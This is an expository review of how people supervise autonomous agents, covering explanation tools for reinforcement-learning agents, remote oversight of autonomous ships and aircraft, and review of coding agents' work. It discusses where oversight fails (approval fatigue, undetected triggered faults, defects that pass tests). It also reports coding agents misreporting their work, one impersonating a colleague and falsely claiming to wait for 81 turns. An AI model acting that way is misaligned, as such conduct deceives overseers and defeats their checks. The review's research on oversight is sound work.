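| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Best moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Worst moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half best, half worst | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The best moments were those the agent valued more than any that could come next, and the worst were those it valued less than any that could come next. The mixture of six kinds of moments in the bottom row also included moments when the agent was very certain or very uncertain about what to do.

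People who saw only common situations could tell which agents would get far, but misjudged which needed help. People who saw only rare situations could tell which agents needed help, but misjudged which would get far. Those who saw an equal mix judged both well. Showing only the worst moments made all three agents look about equally bad. This matters for tools meant to reveal failures, because an operator who has seen only near misses may stop trusting an agent that is usually right, and take over when it would have been safer not to.

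More variety did not always help. People who saw the mixture of all six kinds made poor judgements and were the least confident in their answers. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the clips were too different from each other for people to form a clear impression.

None of the clip selections revealed what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river. People thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was jumping onto logs. In 2,000 test games, it died 3,604 times on the road and never in the river, because it never went there. A tool that takes its clips from an agent's own experience cannot show situations the agent avoids.

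Selecting rare situations may not reveal a pedestrian the agent has overlooked, even though this method does not depend on action values. To measure how often a situation occurs, the tool must first group situations that are the same. In the Frogger study, it grouped them using the agent's own description of what was above, below, left and right of the frog. If a driving agent's description has no entry for a person at the roadside, the tool will count that moment as open road, which will be among the most common situations in the recording.

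### Choosing by results or by disagreement

*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that HIGHLIGHTS can make agents of very different ability look alike. Two agents often agree about which situations are important and may act similarly in them, even if one is much worse everywhere else. To help people tell two agents apart, the paper proposes a summary of situations in which they disagree. Such a summary could also show that one agent has overlooked a pedestrian. If the other agent brakes, the disagreement is visible even though the first agent considers the situation unimportant. This would fail if both agents had learned from the same careful pedestrians and neither braked.

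*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) selected situations by the results the agents actually achieved. In the experiment, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, software proposed a replacement agent, which could be better or worse. Some participants saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just been correcting. Others saw them on a random board, or on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

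When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had been correcting. The second group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. An agent can improve on the board where someone has corrected it and get worse elsewhere, and a person who sees only that board can't detect the decline.

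Participants did not seem to notice which comparison helped them more. They rated the explanations about equally, at 4.98 out of 7 for the familiar board and 4.90 for the board with the biggest difference. They were right that the familiar board better showed how their feedback had changed the agent, but this did not help them reject bad updates. Given a choice, many might have picked the less useful comparison.

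This selection was possible because the game's scoring rules counted a step into lava as a loss whether or not the agent had learned to avoid it. A developer could similarly score collisions in a driving simulator, and an agent that overlooked pedestrians would then do badly wherever it met one. But the simulator would have to include pedestrians who behave dangerously, because Rupprecht's agent would have scored well on streets full of careful ones.

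### Letting people write queries

These tools all decide what people see, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people ask for the behaviour they want to inspect. Users fill in menus to describe how a clip of simulated highway driving should start and end, for example with the car starting in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ending in lane 4. They can also set a condition on what happens in between. The menus allow about 30,000 queries. The tool searches a library of recordings and plays up to four matching clips at a time.

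The researchers compared the tool with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a search for a hidden fault. They built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then started trying to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to find the event that triggered the change. Eight used queries, and five watched up to 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS had ranked by importance. Each student worked for about 45 minutes and thought aloud with a researcher present.

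The students began with an easier exercise on a different faulty agent, choosing the trigger from four options. All eight query users found the trigger by testing the options one at a time. For the main task, everyone watched two clips of the fault, suggested possible triggers and then tested them with their tool.

| Result | Queries (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Included the exact trigger in their first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
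| Revised their first suggestions | 6 | 1 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The query users' first guesses were worse than those of the HIGHLIGHTS users, but their final answers were better. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users had the right answer and then dropped it for a more general one. To confirm that the trigger is lane 2 *and* a car below, a person needs to see what happens in another lane with a car below, and in lane 2 without one. Query users could ask for those clips, while HIGHLIGHTS users saw them only if they happened to be included. HIGHLIGHTS users also complained that many clips began close to a crash, after the trigger had already happened.

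The experiment is too small to establish that queries work better. If the tool made no difference and five of the 13 students were going to find the trigger anyway, four or more of them would be in the larger group about 32% of the time by chance. The task also suited queries because the students knew there was a fault and what it looked like, whereas an operator getting to know a new van knows neither.

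### What people choose to look at

In the main task of Amitai and colleagues' study, the four students who found the exact trigger made 2, 7, 9 and 12 queries, and the four who did not made 3, 3, 7 and 8. The successful students watched more clips on average (39, compared with 21), but one of them needed only eight. No student tried more than 12 of the roughly 30,000 possible queries, so what people think of asking matters far more than how much of the agent's behaviour they could cover.

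The paper describes one student's session in detail, though it does not list every query. The student first asked for clips with the car in lane 2 above another vehicle, to reproduce the fault. They then removed the lane from the query, tried different starting and ending lanes, and tested whether lane 2 alone was enough. This is a good procedure because most of these queries could have proved the student wrong. In the easier exercise, the same student had stopped before testing the last of the four options, after seeing the suspected behaviour in 12 clips in a row.

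In a separate usability study, Amitai and colleagues asked online participants which behaviours interested them, whether or not the tool could show them. Most mentioned critical situations, such as obstacles on the road, merging lanes, emergency vehicles and cars that brake suddenly. People therefore seem to know roughly which situations to look for. But naming a situation takes little effort, and the tool could not express most of these requests, so we cannot tell from the answers what people would have inspected.

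Drivers who choose for themselves when to use automation often avoid the hard cases. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), several drivers described switching on their car's system only where they found it predictable. One avoided city streets because the system "just makes more bad decisions there", and another used it on a stretch of road where they knew it did well. This is a sensible way to stay safe, but it means their experience of the system comes mostly from places where it works. Some noticed that software updates changed its behaviour, so a driver who has avoided city streets for a year will know little about how the current version drives on them.

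Other recent studies gave people some freedom to explore but were not designed to measure how they used it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) gave 131 online participants a planning system they could question about its plans. The researchers kept only people who had used the explanation interface at least once, which excluded anyone who preferred not to ask. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts chose which robot behaviours to compare when training an agent. The resulting agents earned about 61% more reward than those trained with ordinary pairwise comparisons, but the experts were instructed to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

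Newer tools answer a wider range of questions. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let users ask when a team of robots does a task, why it does not do one, and what it does next. Their explanations helped people answer questions about the robots correctly. This is evidence that the answers are useful, but it does not show whether a busy operator would ask about the rare dangerous case. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts with one known failing run of a simulated car and generates similar ones, so a person has to find the first failure by other means.

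Few studies have directly measured what people inspect when they are free to choose, or how this changes with effort. One reason, according to Amitai and colleagues, is that exploring an agent takes motivation, and online workers reasonably want to finish quickly. The researchers therefore recruited students and interviewed them individually, which removes the reluctance to make an effort that an employer would need to know about. An experiment could measure this reluctance by logging every query and varying how long each clip takes to load or how many menus people have to fill in. If the researchers also assigned a loss to each kind of failure, they could compare people's queries with the selection that would minimise expected loss. They would need that comparison to tell whether people under-sample critical cases, and whether easier queries correct this or just produce more clips of ordinary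 driving.

### What each method would find

An example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a recording contains 10,000 driving situations, including 20 in which a person is about to step into the road. The agent recognises 15 of these and misses five. An operator has time to inspect 100 situations.

| How the tool selects | What happens to the five overlooked cases | What else it tends to miss |
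|---|---|---|
| Highest scores from the agent's own values | They look like open road and stay hidden | Anything else the agent misjudges as harmless |
| Most common situations | They are too rare to appear | Nearly all emergencies |
| Rarest situations | They appear only if the tool can recognise people when the agent does not | Everyday habits that show how good the agent is overall |
| Random choice | There is a 5% chance of seeing at least one | Most rare cases of every kind |
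| Worst results in simulation | They appear if the simulated people step out and the agent hits them | Harms that the scoring leaves out |
| The operator's queries | They appear if the operator asks about people and the recordings have the right labels | Anything the operator does not think of |

Random choice is the only method in the table that works without any idea of what the danger is, but it finds very few critical cases. The operator would have to inspect about 4,500 situations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five. Using the agent's own scores is far more efficient for finding the 15 cases it recognises. Those cases are worth inspecting because an agent can notice a pedestrian and still choose the wrong action.

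A developer could find the overlooked cases by combining two of the methods. A simulator can label every person's position, whether or not the agent has detected them. On a real road, a separate detector could provide the same labels, although it would make some errors. The tool could then search for situations in which a person is close to the van's path *and* the agent's score is low. In this recording, that search would return the five cases the agent overlooked and leave out the 15 it recognised. It would also return some harmless moments, such as people waiting on the pavement, which the operator could dismiss quickly. But the search would miss any danger that nobody had thought to label in advance.

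## Getting to know an autonomous aircraft or ship before supervising it

Few operators have a tool that searches recordings for critical situations. Most get to know a system by reading about it, practising with it or trying things out. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared reading with practice in a simulated reconnaissance mission. The 60 participants, aged 18 to 39 and all current or former video game players, each flew one aircraft while software (the "agent") flew another.

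### Reading about an AI aircraft or practising with it

A participant and an agent, each flying an aircraft, had four minutes to find out which dots on a map were hostile and how far the hostile ones' weapons could reach. They could identify a target from a safe distance, but to identify a weapon they had to fly within its range, where it could damage their aircraft. The agent's aircraft was sturdier than the participant's. Participants could let the agent make its own decisions, set its priorities (which part of the map to search, and whether to look for weapons) or send it to a particular point.

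Before the mission, 20 people read a six-page document on how the agent planned its route and chose its targets, and on its strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The last 20, the control group, learned only which commands they could give it. The readers and the control group also had a practice round, but without the agent. Everyone then played four scored rounds.

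Both reading and practice helped people find a good division of labour sooner. Participants who had read or practised were more likely than the control group to send the sturdier aircraft to identify weapons, especially in the first two rounds. The control group gradually learned to do this too, and by the last two rounds all three groups played similarly.

| Group | Average score per round | Standard deviation | Quiz score out of 3 |
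|---|---|---|---|
| Read the document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practised with the agent | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

Average scores hardly differed. The readers' scores varied less, although this difference could be due to chance. Bowers and colleagues attribute the smaller variation to the scoring rules. A player who identified every target and avoided all damage got about 1,300 points. Scoring much higher required a bonus for finishing early, which the team earned only by identifying every weapon. The agent could not do that alone in time, so the human had to take some of the risk. Many who tried lost more points through damage than they gained. Most of the players who left all the danger to the agent were readers, and few of them scored very high or very low.

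The researchers see this as a drawback of the document because it led people to stick to one safe strategy. But the people who read it also had the highest average score in the final round, and their caution might be the better habit in a real mission, where losing an aircraft matters more than saving a few seconds.

People who had practised were more willing to let the agent make its own decisions. Eight of them called its automatic mode effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in those other groups said they had avoided the mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment while the score counted. A practice round gave people a chance to explore before then, but the group that practised also reported more effort and frustration.

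The quiz at the end is weak evidence about understanding because it had only three questions and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The researchers' example question offers two answers. If the others did too, someone who guessed would average 1.5 correct answers, which is what the control group scored. One question asked whether the agent would give priority to a quarter of the map that had six more targets than any other quarter. The correct answer was no, because the agent's rule required at least seven more. Only 45% of the readers got this right. Most participants who commented on the agent's formulas found them too complicated to use during the game.

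None of the questions was about a malfunction, and the agent followed its rules in every round. If a real aircraft made a dangerous error once every ten hours of flying, on average, fewer than 1% of four-minute practice rounds would include one. The experiment is good evidence about how people learn to work with an agent that behaves normally, but it did not test whether they would notice a malfunction.

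### Seven navigators and 56 encounters at sea

Ships that steer themselves around other traffic must follow the international collision regulations (COLREG), which determine which vessel gives way. Supervisors ashore may look after several such ships. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested how well seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, could do this.

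The researchers told the students that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operations centre. When a ship met a difficult situation, it alerted the student, who went to its simulated bridge. An electronic chart there showed a route supposedly proposed by software, which the autopilot would follow unless the student took over. The student had one to two minutes before the manoeuvre began. An experienced navigator had actually drawn the routes beforehand and had deliberately made four of the eight poor, though none would have caused a collision.

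The seven students each handled eight scenarios based on real traffic in a Norwegian fjord, for a total of 56 runs. Independent experts had judged in advance whether a supervisor ought to intervene in each scenario. The students did well in simple traffic, where they could easily see the purpose of the proposed route. All seven stepped in during one scenario that needed intervention, but five also stepped in during a more complicated one that did not. Two of those five then steered into a close encounter with another vessel without realising it.

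Across the 56 runs, students intervened needlessly as often as they failed to intervene in time, so the group as a whole was neither too suspicious nor too trusting, but some students were one or the other. One took over in seven of the eight scenarios, including all four that needed it and three that did not. Another took over in only two, and so missed at least half of the poor proposals. There were five needless interventions in the complicated scenario, and the student who took over seven times must have made at least two more in other scenarios, for a total of at least seven. Failures to intervene in time were equally common, so at least a quarter of the 56 decisions were wrong.

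Several students said they had taken over because they wanted to start the manoeuvre sooner, so some needless interventions did not reflect a disagreement with the software. A button to approve the proposal and carry it out immediately would have let them start sooner without taking control.

The students who felt they understood the software's reasoning best were not noticeably better at deciding when to intervene. With seven people, only a very strong relationship would have shown up, so understanding may still help. But the result suggests that employers should not rely on operators' own judgment of whether they understand a system.

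Half of the proposals were poor, far more than anyone would accept from a ship in service. Because of the low-prevalence effect, a supervisor who had approved 200 sound proposals in a row might do worse with the next bad one than these students did. The students also knew from the flag exactly when to look. A ship that fails to detect a fishing boat will not raise a flag about it, so the supervisor will have no reason to visit the bridge.

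In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 participants, some navigators and some gamers, each dealt with one event that the automation detected and handed over, and one that they had to detect themselves. They performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, and when they had no decision support. Watching passively for 30 minutes instead of five affected how bored they were but had little effect on performance, although 30 minutes is short compared with a normal four-hour watch.

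Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. Experience steering ships may therefore be a poor substitute for learning how a particular automated ship behaves. But the experiment divided 32 people by five factors, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

### Why this manoeuvre and not that one?

All seven of the Norwegian students wanted a "trial function" that would fast-forward the traffic and show how a proposed manoeuvre would turn out. Another approach is to give the supervisor a *contrastive explanation*, which explains why the software proposed one manoeuvre rather than another the supervisor might have expected. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces these explanations for a widely used type of collision-avoidance planner.

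The planner considers many combinations of speed and course. It gives each one a cost for collision risk, for breaking the regulations and for departing from the planned course or speed, among other things, and picks the combination with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the tool compares it with an alternative, finds the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the biggest advantage, and turns that into a sentence. Here is an example with invented costs:

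| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | Breaking the regulations | Departing from the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Slow down | 40 | 0 | 5 | 45 |

Turning scores better than slowing down mainly because its collision cost is 30 points lower, so the explanation would be that turning keeps the ship farther from the other vessel. It would omit that slowing down departs less from the plan, because the tool searches only for points in favour of the proposal. A supervisor who has to accept or reject the proposal also needs to know the best argument against it.

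The costs also come from the planner. If it has not detected a small boat to starboard, it will underestimate the collision cost of turning, and the explanation will sound just as convincing. Tools that select critical situations using an agent's own estimates have the same weakness. This weakness could not appear in the study by Jose and colleagues because their simulated planner had the exact position of every vessel.

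Four experienced mariners tried the tool. Each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. Afterwards they rated the explanations highly for helping them understand the planner's reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that reading the explanations added to their work. One paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the map made the plan obvious. Another thought explanations would be most useful, and might save time, when several ships were involved.

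We can learn little from these opinions about whether the mariners supervised any better. All four accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single ship. In the third encounter, two vessels were approaching head-on, and three of the mariners declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and make a manoeuvre that would break one of the regulations. The study had no agreed right answers and nobody worked without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations led to better decisions. Jose and colleagues did not set out to measure performance, and they warn that the mariners may have liked the tool partly because it was new.

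A larger survey has a similar gap. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 seafarers and nautical students pictures of two traffic situations. Respondents first described what they would do, then saw an assistant's decision and how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced it. They found the assistant easy to understand but typically disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do.

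The assistant's advice was always right, and respondents had mostly judged the situations correctly by themselves, so they had little to change. The survey could not show whether they would have resisted bad advice. Several respondents feared that junior officers would stop judging traffic on their own, and that a faulty sensor could lead the assistant to recommend something dangerous.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to test displays that showed nautical students and licensed navigators different parts of a system's reasoning. It measured their awareness as well as their opinions. Participants preferred the displays that projected how traffic would develop, much as the seven students had requested. But the displays did not improve every aspect of their awareness, and participants tended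 to become passive in their decisions.

Madsen (2024) is more favourable in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, a set of slides about his research, which reports that such displays improved performance. Both accounts can be true, because a supervisor who has become passive will intervene less often, and this looks like good judgement as long as most of the proposals are sound. A test has to include bad proposals to distinguish passivity from good judgement.

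### Learning about complacency instead of equipment

The content of familiarisation may matter as much as how it is delivered. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) describes a Newcastle University experiment that tested this with 60 seafarers, half of them qualified officers and half cadets with at least a year at sea. Each person saw one of two five-minute videos and then kept watch on a simulated bridge for half an hour. One video explained automation bias, complacency and how to stay aware of the situation. The other explained how autopilots, electronic charts and radar might develop into autonomous navigation.

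The ship was on autopilot, and the seafarers had paperwork to do. After 12 and a half minutes, the main compass began to drift by one degree a minute. It kept showing the correct heading of 270 degrees while the ship turned slowly to port, and by the end the ship was about 17 degrees off course. Bainbridge described this kind of masked fault. Anyone who checked the main compass against the second one could have seen the difference. An alarm sounded 12 and a half minutes after the drift began, when the ship had strayed too far from its track.

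Of the 30 people who watched the video about complacency, 15 noticed the fault, compared with three of the 30 who watched the technical video. If the videos made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than two of every 1,000 experiments. Cadets who watched the complacency video did no worse than qualified officers who watched the technical one.

This result is more encouraging than those of Skitka and the Berlin researchers, whose students often made errors despite a warning. The Newcastle video may have worked better because it explained how complacency arises and how to resist it. However, the seafarers watched it just before the exercise, so they may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for. Everyone watched a video, so another possibility is that the technical one made people trust the equipment more.

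Even in the better group, half missed the fault. Across the whole study, only half of those who noticed it did so before the alarm, and only three of the 60 people diagnosed it correctly. A general video can prompt people to look at a second compass, but it doesn't teach them what a particular failure looks like.

### How testers choose their cases

Long before operators meet an autonomous ship, testers must decide whether it is safe enough to use. There are far too many possible encounters to try them all at sea, so much of the testing takes place in simulation. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that generates encounters and automatically scores the ship's behaviour against COLREG.

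Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, explain how such a test works. A program sets the positions, courses and speeds of the vessels in a simulator, and the navigation system steers its ship through the encounter. A second program scores the result. A search method then uses the scores to create new encounters similar to those the system handled badly, and the cycle repeats. Most of the testing therefore covers the kinds of encounter in which the system has already shown weaknesses.

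To search in this way, the program needs a score that measures how close the ship came to failing. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) is one attempt to provide this score, using requirements written in a formal language so that a computer can check each simulation against them. For example, if a ship must stay at least 200 metres from others, a run with a closest distance of 350 metres passes with a margin of 150 metres, and one with a closest distance of 210 metres passes with a margin of only 10. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can estimate the margin in encounters nobody has simulated yet, and how uncertain each estimate is. A tester can use it to pick encounters where the margin is probably small or very uncertain.

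Unlike scores based on an agent's own estimates, this margin depends on the ships' actual positions in the simulator. If the navigation system overlooks a fishing boat and nearly hits it, the run gets a bad score, but this can happen only if the simulator models such errors. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a traffic simulator to study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of the information it receives about its surroundings.

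Some parts of COLREG are hard to turn into a score. The regulations require ships to act in "ample time" and to observe "good seamanship", terms that are deliberately vague so that they fit many situations. If a programmer defines ample time as five minutes, a ship that turns ten seconds late fails, although a navigator might see no difference between that and turning on time.

This is one reason to keep human testers. According to Vasanthan and colleagues, testers set up and monitor the automatic process, examine its results and spot-check individual cases. They also run their own encounters, chosen from earlier tests, known problem areas, risk assessments, weaknesses they have noticed in the system, and past accidents. The paper describes what testers are expected to do but has no data on how well they do it.

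Random spot-checks would rarely catch an error by the scoring program. If the program passed 9,500 encounters and ten of those passes were wrong, a tester would need to replay about 2,500 encounters for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Checking the runs that only just passed would be quicker if the program's mistakes are mostly in borderline cases. It would not help if the program scored a dangerous manoeuvre well above the pass mark because nobody had written a rule against it. An experienced navigator might recognise such a manoeuvre immediately, but only if they replayed that run.

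### Which methods reach the rare cases

A document can warn an operator in one sentence about a fault that occurs once in ten years. Practice cannot match that unless someone stages the fault. But whoever writes the document has to know about the fault, and the operator has to recognise it when it happens. In Bowers and colleagues' study, 20 people read about the agent's strengths and weaknesses before the mission, but eight said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

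Through practice, people learn what ordinary behaviour looks like, which they need to know to notice a departure from it. But they encounter failures during practice only if trainers stage them, as the Berlin researchers did. That training helped only with the type of failure practised, so a ship's supervisors would need separate exercises for a drifting compass, an undetected boat and a poor choice of manoeuvre.

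Of the three, only free exploration could lead an operator to a failure that no author or trainer had thought of. People do not seem to use it that way by default. In the reconnaissance mission, many used the practice round to try out the automatic mode, which is a sensible way to learn it but not a search for its faults. An employer could ask trainees to find an encounter that the ship handles badly and let them place the other vessels themselves. None of these experiments tried that. Researchers could easily test it by giving two groups the same time in a simulator, asking one to get used to the ship and the other to make it fail, and then comparing how many hidden faults each group caught later.

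The automatic tests could also provide practice cases, since they produce many difficult encounters that few navigators would meet in a career. Developers will normally fix the worst failures before the ship enters service, so trainees would mostly see the system succeed, but they would still learn how the ship behaves in critical cases, when the safety margin is small. The trainer would have to mix these cases with ordinary traffic and some deliberately bad proposals. Otherwise trainees would learn to expect danger in every encounter, or to assume the ship will always escape it.

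An operator's knowledge of a ship can also go out of date. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that software updates can change a ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, and that the current rules do not explicitly require new software tests after a change. A company could rerun its whole library of encounters after every update and show operators those in which the ship now behaves differently. Reviewing these would take an operator much less time than learning the system again, and would cover rare encounters that might not occur at sea before the next update.

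## Reviewing the work of AI coding agents

A *coding agent* is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, then edits files, runs commands and tests the result until it reports that the task is finished. The person who made the request usually has to supervise the work as well, which makes them the operator. A shipping company can rerun its library of encounters after a software update to see what has changed, but a programmer has no such library for code that an agent has just written.

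### What the operator can inspect

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add refunds to a gym's billing program.

| What the operator can inspect | Example | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | The agent asks to run a command that changes the customer database | Whether the code is right |
| Plan | Change how the program adds up charges, then test it | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
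| Steps taken | A log of every file read, command run and result | Errors buried in a log too long to read |
| Changed code | The lines added and removed | Effects on parts of the program that did not change |
| Test results | All 12 tests pass | Anything the tests do not cover |

Permission requests and plans come before the agent acts, so the operator can use them to prevent harm. The other records help the operator judge work the agent has already done. An agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that it solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four AI models on 50 tasks. One model handed in work every time, but an independent check found that it solved the task only 44% of the time.

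The log of an agent's steps can contain clues that its result does not. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An operator who read only the latest report would have seen nothing odd.

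*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses that run as an example and analyses 95 other failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. An operator might have done so, although this is harder than the figure suggests, because the analysis began with runs that had failed, whereas an operator does not know whether there is an error to find. An AI model annotated the runs, so the annotations may also contain errors.

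### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Anthropic attributes this partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

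Most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they seem to read plans more closely than single commands. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. Their responses to dangerous commands are a better test of how carefully they review.

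To test how well people review an agent's commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use Claude Code in a practice environment. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

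This decline fits the low-prevalence effect, since the testers had seen dozens of harmless requests before the dangerous one. They also had less reason to read closely than a programmer at work, because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap is too large for modest bias to explain.

Requiring a person's approval in addition to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused six dangerous commands that the check allowed, but approved 800 that it blocked. Another 110 got past both the check and the testers.

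In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, although it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode's check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### How experienced users supervise

Before auto mode existed, users could already turn off permission requests, and experienced users did so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between user messages and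 typically lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in only when needed is reasonable if the operator is watching and the agent's mistakes are easy to undo, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in a second.

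The interruptions show that some users were watching, but not that they were catching serious errors. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is also between different kinds of people. It covers users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

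Auto mode does not replace code review. It checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the code is correct. It lets the agent edit files within the project without a check because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits later. If the agent writes code that mishandles refunds in a gym's billing program, auto mode will not stop it.

### Errors that pass the tests

A *silent defect* is an error in code that passes the available checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such errors in an agent's work. All 36 participants could program in Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the checks for the third. The order varied between participants.

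Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, the researchers showed them which of their three solutions were right.

People readily noticed the visible failures, which came with a comment explaining the problem, but they resolved far fewer silent defects. The table shows how far they got with these tasks, leaving out one with no usable outcome.

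| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Resolved the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, including most of the people who missed defects. In the second round, participants did not check more often, but their checks were more useful and they understood the results better. One participant said that failing a task in the first round had made them suspect a trap. Programmers are seldom told which of their last three pieces of code were wrong, so the second-round figure may be too optimistic for ordinary work.

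Success also depended heavily on the defect. People resolved the defect in nine of 12 attempts at a billing task, but in only one of 12 at a task that merged overlapping gym classes. The defect in the gym task was that the code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten. The overall rate of 39% therefore depended as much on the defects the researchers chose as on the people looking for them.

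### Generic and diagnostic tests

The billing task shows why extra checking often failed. The program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version also ignored refunds. This table shows three possible tests with invented amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
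| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

A *diagnostic test* gives different results for correct code and code with the suspected defect. Only the test in the bottom row is diagnostic for this defect. Testing a single charge is generic, because almost any version of the program would pass. Testing a cancelled charge is more thoughtful, since it addresses one of the task's requirements, but it checks for a different mistake.

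In each round, two of the agent's three solutions passed the automatic checks, and one of those two was wrong, so a solution that passed had a 50% chance of being defective. Passing the single-charge test as well would leave that chance at 50%, because the correct and defective versions both give the right answer for single charges. Passing the refund test would rule out this defect. Ten more single-charge tests would add no information, though they might make a reviewer more confident in the code.

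To write a diagnostic test, a person first has to think of what could be wrong. Asking the agent to check its own code leaves that step to the agent. An agent that has misread a rule about refunds could write tests based on the same misreading, and its code would pass them.

Even a diagnostic test is useful only if the person understands the result. In 35 of the 71 tasks, people produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those tasks they did not recognise what it meant. They resembled the Berlin students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

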